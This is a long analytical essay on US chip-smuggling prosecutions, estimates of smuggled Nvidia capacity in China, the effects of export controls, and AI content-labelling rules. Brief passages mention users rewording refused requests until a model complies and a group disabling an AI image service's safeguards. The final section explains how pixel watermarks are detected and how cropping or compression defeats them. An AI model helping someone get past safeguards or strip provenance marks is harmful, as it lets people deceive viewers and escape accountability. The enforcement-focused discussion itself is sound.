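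Prosecutors say Shao paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers, and arranged their shipment to China. He allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, the US attorney said, and one of Shao's companies makes components for missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

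Oreskovic (2026) points out in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed, and it does not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part.

The alleged military link is the closest the case comes to the harm that the chip controls exist to prevent, but prosecutors could win on all three counts without proving that any server reached an army laboratory.

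### An invented brand and a realtor

The other prosecutions involve smaller sums, and some involve simpler lies. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu's shipments went out as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he faced up to ten years in prison, and his company faced a fine of up to twice the gain from the offence.

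Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Tom Gong. In one part of the scheme, workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and described the goods on export papers as "computer parts" (FOX 26 Houston, *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*). A careless clerk might write "computer parts" on a form, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason to put an invented brand on someone else's product. Neither Yuan nor Gong had been convicted when prosecutors announced the charges.

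In a Tampa case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced a conspiracy charge against four people living in the United States. Two of them ran the alleged buyer, Janford Realtor, which according to prosecutors had never completed a property deal. Dennis reports that the firm received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, that the group exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. The false name may have helped the group get past a busy supplier, but in court it is more likely to help the prosecution, since jurors will wonder why a property firm needed hundreds of AI chips.

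False export papers can help a smuggler at first. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors allege that servers left for Malaysia or Singapore with papers that seemed valid because neither destination needed a licence at the time. False papers become evidence only once somebody learns where the goods went. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for several such countries, which will make smugglers tell more of their lies before a shipment leaves.

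Trying to keep China out of the record can prove that a defendant knew the sale was illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to buy chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. According to court records reported by Fortune (2026), one defendant, Stanley Yi Zheng, texted another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and told him to delete the lines that did. When the other man replied that they had already shared the details, Zheng allegedly wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us." If the messages are genuine, they are probably the best evidence in the case, because Zheng would have had no reason to send them if selling to China had been legal.

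### Removed labels and accepted terms

Labelling rules could produce evidence in the same way. If an AI company embeds a mark in every image it makes, a fraudster who wants to pass an image off as a photograph has to remove the mark, and that removal could be evidence. Peeling off a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer is a close physical equivalent. Chinese law already forbids maliciously deleting or altering AI labels.

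A missing mark is weak evidence of deception because marks often disappear by accident, for instance when someone takes a screenshot or an app compresses a file. Suppose 1,000 people each post an AI-made picture of a politician, 100 of them to deceive and 900 as harmless fun. The mark is missing from 90 of the deceptive pictures and 540 of the harmless ones. Only 14% of the unmarked pictures are then deceptive, compared with 10% of all the pictures. But if 30 of the deceivers and nine of the others used software made for removing marks, 77% of the people who used it are deceivers. These numbers are invented, but if real cases are similar, investigators should look for evidence of deliberate removal, such as files on a computer or a payment for the software, rather than for a missing mark.

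Since 1998, American copyright law has forbidden people to remove information that identifies a work's author or owner, but only if they know, or have reason to know, that this will help to hide or enable an infringement. A law on AI marks with the same condition would not apply to a user who removes a mark just by cropping a picture to fit a screen.

A usage policy can also help show that a user knew an act was banned. A user who accepted terms that ban malware can't easily say he thought writing it was allowed. Acceptance alone is weak evidence, because few people read the terms they accept. A refusal is stronger evidence. If a model declines a request and explains why, and the user then disguises the request until the model complies, the company's log shows that he was specifically warned and tried to get around the refusal.

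Microsoft made a similar argument in a civil case. In December 2024 it sued a group that, it said, had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI image service, disabled the safeguards and sold access to others. It said that its terms of use prohibited this conduct and that getting past the safeguards had taken deliberate effort. A criminal court would demand stronger proof, and the stolen credentials would have counted heavily against the group even without a usage policy.

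Prosecuting people just for breaching a website's terms has gone badly. In 2008 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Lori Drew, who had helped create a false MySpace profile used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. Drew had not broken any law written for such cruelty, so prosecutors argued that breaching MySpace's terms made her use of its computers unauthorized. The judge threw out the convictions in 2009 because a law that made it a crime to break a website's terms would be too vague. It is therefore safer for prosecutors to use a usage policy as evidence of what a person knew than to treat breaking it as an offence.

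### Punishing the paperwork

Laws against proxy crimes can punish people who have done no harm. The legal scholars Piotr Bystranowski and Murat Mungan use the term for conduct that isn't harmful in itself but is closely linked to a harmful act. The link is never perfect. For example, a shopkeeper may deposit $9,500 at a time because his insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash. In the early 2010s the Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses because their deposits looked like structuring, but in 2017 a Treasury inspector general found that most of the money in the cases it sampled seemed to come from legal business. Congress has since limited such seizures to money from illegal sources or money used to conceal some other crime.

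Requiring prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the act was illegal protects some innocent people, but not all. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had split up a payment to a casino, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew this was illegal. Congress dropped that requirement within months, which made convictions easier and put more innocent people at risk. The chip controls are better designed, since only wilful violations can lead to prison. But BIS can impose civil fines for honest mistakes, and these will fall mostly on people who try to follow the rules, because they fill in the forms and can be found.

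William Stuntz, a Harvard law professor, had a broader worry about the leverage that makes proxy offences useful. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) he argued that when criminal codes contain many broad and overlapping offences, prosecutors in effect decide what the law is, because they choose whom to charge and with what. They can also pile up charges to make a trial too risky for the defendant. The three original charges against Liaw together carry up to 30 years for what is largely one scheme. Judges rarely impose anything near the maximum, but a threat of that size could persuade a minor participant with a decent defence to plead guilty and testify.

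Stuntz later returned to Capone in *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005), written with Daniel Richman. They objected less to the unfairness to Capone than to what other people learned from the case. Criminals and voters can see from a murder conviction that the state punishes murder. When a gangster is convicted of tax evasion, other gangsters learn to pay their taxes, and voters cannot tell whether the police are making progress against organized crime.

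This objection has less force against the chip prosecutions, because a defendant who lied about where servers were going faces punishment for that lie and for the export it concealed. Other exporters therefore get a fairly clear message. The objection would apply more strongly if prosecutors used a faulty AI label to jail someone they suspected of an unrelated fraud. A legislature can lower that risk by keeping penalties for a missing label small and reserving prison for people who removed a label to deceive.

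Prosecutors in chip smuggling cases have a credibility problem because the same government has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to vetted customers in China. A defendant can ask why his sale threatened national security and the approved ones did not. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested an answer in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. A Commerce Department licensing officer could testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. Some experts told CyberScoop that prosecuting people who knowingly broke the law is separate from deciding which chips to sell. That seems legally right, but jurors may be less willing to convict someone for selling chips without a licence when others now have licences to sell them.

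### Fugitives and lost evidence

Many of the people who organize chip smuggling live where American police cannot arrest them. Of the four men charged in the two Super Micro indictments, Chang and Shao are at large, and prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan. The final buyers in China are even harder to arrest, and they include the determined evaders whom the controls most need to stop.

Still, a scheme that buys American servers usually needs someone in or near the United States. Liaw and Sun were both in California when agents arrested them. Payments for the servers passed through New York banks, which keep records. Other governments can also prosecute. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. Even a fugitive can't safely travel to any country that might hand him over. These risks fall mainly on sellers and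 brokers, and a Chinese buyer who loses one broker can look for another.

Prosecutors can also lose evidence they were counting on. EconoTimes surveyed five chip prosecutions and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one, but it doesn't name the case or give the court's reasons. American judges commonly exclude evidence when investigators searched a phone or an office unlawfully, or questioned a suspect without the required warnings. Cases that depend on a few encrypted messages are especially vulnerable to such rulings. Cases that rely on false shipping papers are less vulnerable, because the freight company, the bank and the manufacturer may each hold a copy.

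In a separate ruling, Houston judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to hand over internal White House communications about chip sales to China, which could have forced prosecutors to choose between releasing the documents and risking the case. He withdrew the order and delayed the trial in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

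None of this helps against legal avoidance. The Chinese companies that legally rented chips abroad before November 2026 left prosecutors with no lie to prove. Smugglers can also learn what to avoid from indictments that describe a hair dryer or a careless text message, though a group that puts nothing in writing will find it harder to move servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

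## Have US chip export controls worked despite smuggling?

The prosecutions show that smugglers get advanced chips into China, but not how many. Judging the controls requires knowing that number and how many more chips China would have without them, and nobody knows either number precisely. Since most defenders of the controls care about the American lead, the natural measure is China's share of the world's AI chips.

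### Four years of rules and responses

The controls have changed repeatedly since October 2022, and chip companies, smugglers and the Chinese government have adapted each time.

| Date | US change | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, nearly as fast but with slower connections between chips |
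| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, in practice a ban | Smuggling surged |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 ban | Beijing restricted imports of the H20 |
| December 2025 onwards | Sales of the H200 to China, with case-by-case licensing in 2026 | Beijing held up imports |
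| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Banks and suppliers had already begun to pull back |

The early rules were easy to avoid legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign AI chips. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in simple (8-bit) calculations per second. About 400,000 of that total came from A800s, H800s, H20s and a similar AMD chip, which their makers had designed or adapted to stay within the limits.

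More recently, Beijing's restrictions have limited sales too. The think tank IFP says Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month the approvals had come through. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026).

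### Counting from both ends

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain outside China and then reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each of these points.

To estimate smuggling from the diversion end, Epoch added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch then discounted the allegations, assuming that between half and all of the alleged Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed. It scaled the figure up to allow for undiscovered smuggling,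 which gave a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the resale end by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers, the total would be 112,500 chips a year if each sold 1,500, and 375,000 if each sold 5,000. The evidence for these volumes is thin, because the *Wall Street Journal* had spoken to 25 sellers and the *New York Times* to 11. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while the buyers arrange the rest themselves. The median from this method is about 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

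Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either separate interval because averaging independent estimates partly cancels their errors. But these two are not fully independent, since several cases appear on both lists and much of the evidence came from the same newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

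### The detection rate decides the answer

The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch's median is about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Epoch's discounts imply that very roughly 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. Dividing that by 25% gives a total of about 600,000 smuggled, compared with 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

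| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

The range in this table is close to Epoch's whole interval for the diversion end, so most of the uncertainty there comes from the detection rate. The two versions of the interval differ only at the low end, where their totals are about 60,000 apart.

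Epoch based its 25% detection rate on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It reasoned that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems right for a company that orders thousands of servers from one supplier, but less so for a trader who moves a few dozen chips at a time. If small traders smuggle many of the chips, applying one rate to everyone will underestimate the total.

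New cases can change estimates of smuggling substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. Grunewald cites a report in The Information in which two people who know an executive linked to Megaspeed said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If that is accurate, this one network could account for more than a third of Epoch's median. But Nvidia has since said it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

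### Do other estimates agree?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, gives the first well-known estimate, a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

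ChinaTalk's cumulative figure is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. All three estimates are compatible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch took its ranges for sellers largely from CNAS.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could easily cause such a gap, because smugglers have a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since selling these chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch.

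If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one route, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median. But some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Customs agencies' figures often differ because one agency records where goods were made and the other where they went next, and the customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

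In *No Red Flags*, the research firm SemiAnalysis makes the much larger claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s, and more H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer. The figure also runs to late 2026, a year later than Epoch's. It rests partly on private data that the firm sells to subscribers. The public evidence is that the average server arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI servers, and that this average rose sharply in 2026.

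That rise came after July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring exporters to give the government 30 days' notice before shipping advanced US chips (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). In October 2026 Malaysian officials seized $12.2 million of servers that had been declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The seizure was worth about 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found for the previous two years.

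### What smuggling adds to China's share

According to Epoch, public allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China has legally imported or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million. ChinaTalk separately counts about 1.36 million, with 460,000 from legal imports and 904,000 from domestic chips. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million.

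| What China has at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1.2 million | 5.5% |
| The same plus smuggling, low estimate | 1.5 million | 6.8% |
| The same plus smuggling, median | 1.9 million | 8.5% |
| The same plus smuggling, high estimate | 2.8 million | 12.7% |
| Median, plus chips rented abroad | 2.9 million | 13.1% |

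Smuggling at the median estimate therefore increases China's stock of computing capacity by about 55%, which is a lot for Chinese AI companies, but it raises China's share of the world total by only three percentage points. Even at the high estimate, where most of China's capacity is smuggled, China has about an eighth of the world total. In an independent tally based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI capacity added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

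The table shows the stock on one date, and that stock is growing fast. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A smuggling network that moves the same number of the same chips every year therefore supplies a shrinking share of the total. Smugglers have to keep moving more chips, or newer ones, to hold China's share steady.

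### What would China have bought?

Measuring the effect of the controls also requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without them. China was one of Nvidia's largest markets before the rules tightened, and in November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other newly restricted destinations had consistently accounted for about 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying on that scale, it would have far more than 1.9 million H100-equivalents now.

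| China's share of world stock without controls (hypothetical) | China's stock without controls | Reduction due to controls, with median smuggling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 million | 15% |
| 15% | 3.3 million | 44% |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 58% |

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the smuggling estimate. With a baseline of 20%, even the high smuggling estimate leaves a reduction of 36%. With a baseline of 10%, the same amount of smuggling would put China above the level it would have reached without controls. The controls could not plausibly have had that effect, so at least one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

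China's share might have fallen even without the controls. American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres since 2023, and China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch. But the largest Chinese buyers are companies like ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which can pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. They have also been willing to pay high prices for smuggled chips and to rent large numbers abroad, which suggests that they wanted many more than they could buy legally. Without the controls, a Chinese share of 15% or more seems likelier than 10%, though nobody has good evidence on this.

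Beijing's import limits make it harder to estimate how many American chips China would have imported in 2026 without US controls, because the limits would have kept some out anyway. But Beijing may have imposed those limits because the US controls led it to avoid depending on American suppliers.

### The price of a smuggled chip

Export controls can make chips more expensive even when people evade them. Epoch estimates that chips resell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, a broker sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, compared with an original price of about $25,000 based on Epoch's figures for other cases. At those prices, a company with $1 billion to spend could buy 20,000 H100s instead of 40,000. Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's support, so a buyer may struggle to repair a large cluster.

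These prices suggest that the controls have made chips harder to get, since buyers would not pay double for chips they could easily find elsewhere. But the evidence on scarcity is mixed. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

High resale prices also make smuggling harder to deter. The reseller in the earlier example, whose buyer paid 1.5 times the normal price, broke even at a one-in-six chance of paying the maximum fine. At twice the normal price, the reseller would break even at a one-in-four chance. Epoch's median detection rate is also about one in four, but it includes smuggling that only journalists have exposed, and most of the people involved have paid no fine. Sharing the extra profit with brokers and shippers lowers the break-even chance somewhat, but fines alone probably can't make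 this trade unprofitable.

### What happened during the H20 ban

The H20 ban of April 2025 gives some idea of how much smuggling replaces legal trade. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the ban, China had legally imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s over about five quarters, or roughly 44,000 a quarter. The smuggled chips therefore had about as much raw computing power as the legal imports that the ban cut off.

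Displacement was probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because some of those chips would have arrived without the ban. It is also easy to understate the H20's capacity. Its large memory bandwidth matters more for running a finished model than for training one, and ChinaTalk argues that it runs finished models better than the H100. The ban cut the supply of chips suited to serving users. But grey-market buyers mostly wanted the B200, which has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so the ban seems to have pushed some companies from weak legal chips to powerful forbidden ones.

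When the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall at first. Epoch can't tell whether demand recovered after Beijing blocked H20 imports. If it did, China's import limits were raising that demand.

### Chips that never entered China

Chinese companies also rented advanced chips abroad, which was largely unrestricted until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than its estimate for legal imports, smuggling or domestic production. The largest part of this is a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would say.

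Delays over long-distance connections don't seem to prevent Chinese companies from training large models on chips abroad, although ChinaTalk suspects they do. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with others in the same building, and the training data need to arrive only once. Fortune (2025) recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. Chinese rules on moving users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

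The US government seems to have known little about the scale of this rental. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still working out how Chinese companies used Nvidia chips abroad, in a review prompted by Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Counting rented chips roughly doubles the advanced capacity that the controls have failed to deny. Renting in Malaysia may be tolerable if the aim was to keep chips out of Chinese military laboratories, since the owner can cut off the customer. But if the aim was to slow down Chinese AI companies, it is a failure about as large as smuggling, or larger.

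### Does the lead in chips matter?

Supporters of the controls say frontier AI rewards scale, because a company with more chips can train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more users. The Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best and says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. China also can't make enough chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. BIS added controls on that memory in December 2024, one of several expansions that ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* lists. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

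According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Anthropic and other supporters of the controls also argue that AI may soon help build its own successors, which would make a lead in computing power decisive within months. On this view, the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety's sake only if the controls slow China too.

Critics, most prominently Nvidia, argue that the controls give up a market and strengthen a competitor. China had spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the ban, and when the ban came, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Huang argues that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American hardware. The American Action Forum adds that foreign suppliers can fill the gap left by American companies. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese engineers, forced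 to work with less hardware, have made AI progress depend less on how much of it they have, although it grants that the controls gained time.

The quality of Chinese models is the critics' best evidence that the controls have not worked. CNAS (2025) said the gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China should widen if technical trends continued and the controls took effect. A year later, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models, though it called the American side dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. The predicted widening has so far not appeared in AI models, the measure that supporters of the controls care about most.

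This counts against the controls as enforced, but chips could still be important, since many strong Chinese models may depend on American chips. CNAS looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, ran most of its service on Western hardware and that using Huawei's chips had delayed its next model. According to financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Chinese companies have also allegedly copied American models by training on their outputs, which takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch.

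Critics predicted that the controls would create a Chinese rival to Nvidia. This does not seem to be happening quickly, since Epoch expects Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's. That may be because other US controls, on chipmaking equipment and memory, hold Huawei back. Critics could still argue that self-sufficiency takes ten years rather than four. Beijing has been willing to turn away H200s that Chinese companies wanted, which suggests that it accepts short-term losses to become self-sufficient.

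Rhodium estimated how many times larger the stock of chips in the United States would be in 2030 than the stock available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent.

| US lead in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington lets China rent through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington strictly enforces controls on smuggling, rental and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

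If Chinese production grows at the same pace either way, strict enforcement always produces a larger lead. But if the critics are right that strict controls cause production to grow fast instead of slowly, the choice is between the top left and the bottom right of the table, and the lead is 5 times in both. The controls would then have cost American companies their sales in China without increasing the 2030 lead, although the lead would have been larger in the meantime. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the 2027 lead is 12 times instead of 6.

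The best evidence for deciding between the two sides would be how much of Beijing's investment in chips is a response to American rules. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, which favours the supporters. Comparing Chinese companies' orders for domestic chips before and after the H20 ban would be better evidence, but the price of smuggled chips and government pressure changed at about the same time as the ban. For now, the controls have probably kept China's stock of chips well below what it would otherwise be. Their effect on Chinese AI models is much harder to judge, perhaps largely because of the rented chips.

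### Closing the gaps

The November 2026 rule addresses rental through the computing threshold for data centres described earlier. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner who imports chips for local customers and then starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company needs a licence. To reduce smuggling, the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt, but the exporter must report those sales. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

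Suppliers and lenders reacted quickly, some before the rule came out. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia were on hold. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Companies with a lot to lose were acting to comply, which also held up Malaysian projects that had nothing to do with China.

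Smugglers can respond by moving to countries that aren't on the list. Chinese companies also still have a large legal option, since they may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. This doesn't count as an export because the servers never leave the country.

Location checks would help against smuggling whichever route it takes. CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. In one method, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a key stored inside it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within four milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow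 connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a distant chip can't look closer unless someone steals its key.

Such a check would have defeated the replicas in the Super Micro case, because a dummy server with a real serial number can't sign a response. BIS could also count the chips that stopped responding, which would replace Epoch's guess about the detection rate with something close to a measurement. A missing response wouldn't prove smuggling, since chips break and owners unplug them, but it would help inspectors decide where to look. The checks would do nothing about rental, because a chip in Johor sends the same response whoever is using it. According to CNAS, BIS could require the checks as a condition of export licences under its existing powers. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, was written to make them compulsory.

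Investigators also have to act on what the checks find. In mid-2025 BIS had a total budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. About $55 million of the agency's spending went on enforcement. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases had made $140 million. One of the large cases from 2024 could bring a penalty of more than $200 million, so extra investigators might pay for themselves if the people they catch have money the United States can collect.

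CNAS also proposes paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator's programme has led to penalties of at least $7 billion since 2011. Chip smugglers employ freight agents, warehouse staff and bookkeepers who know that the paperwork is false and earn little from it. Most of them would make far more from a reward of 10% to 30% of a $200 million penalty than from the job.

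## What do AI labels achieve when much content goes unlabelled?

A missing label can affect more than one picture, whereas a smuggled chip adds to one buyer's computing power without changing any other chip. People who see labels on some content may draw conclusions about content without them, so the value of a labelling rule depends partly on how viewers interpret unlabelled pictures.

### Who has to label what

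China has the broadest rules. Since 1 September 2025, they have bound AI companies, app stores, social media platforms and the people who post. Inside Privacy (2025) describes two kinds of label. AI companies must add an explicit label, which people can see or hear, where content could mislead the public. They must also add an implicit label, which is information stored in the file (metadata), such as the company's name. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata. They mark content as AI-made if they find it, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-made if they find neither but detect signs of AI.

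Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the EU's grace period until 2 December covered only the provider's duty to add machine-readable marks. Since 2 August, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose doesn't count as a deployer, so a hobbyist who posts a fake video has no duty under the AI Act. Platforms that only pass content on have no such duty either. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), the EU merely encourages them to preserve labels from other companies' AI systems. The separate Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks of such content, and lists prominent marking as one way to do so.

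California delayed its rules from January to August 2026. Unlike the EU's, they don't cover text, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes.

| | China | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Hidden label always, visible label where the public could be confused | Machine-readable mark | Hidden disclosure and a free detection tool |
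| Platforms | Must detect and label AI content | No labelling duty under the AI Act | Duties for large platforms from 2027 |
| People who post | Must declare AI content | Professional users only, for deepfakes and some text | No duty |

### How marks get lost

Cropping a picture can remove a visible label, and taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove metadata. The main industry standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature so that software can tell if anyone has altered the record of a file's origin, but the signature can't stop the record from getting lost.

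A watermark, in the technical sense, is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a simple version, the AI company makes each of an image's 250,000 pixels one unit brighter or darker, a change too small to see, following a secret pattern that looks random. To check an image, the company's software subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies each result by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages the products. In an unmarked image, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the average is close to zero. If brightness typically varies by 50 units, chance moves the average by only about 50/√250,000 = 0.1. In a marked image the average is about 1, ten times what chance would usually produce.

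Compression and cropping make this watermark harder to detect. If heavy compression wipes out two-thirds of the brightness changes, the average falls to about 0.3, which is only three times the chance variation. If someone crops the image to a hundredth of its area, only 2,500 pixels remain and chance moves the average by 1, so the software can no longer tell marked images from unmarked ones. Commercial systems are more robust, but they face the same trade-off, because making the pattern harder to destroy also makes it easier to see. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave out the watermarking step.

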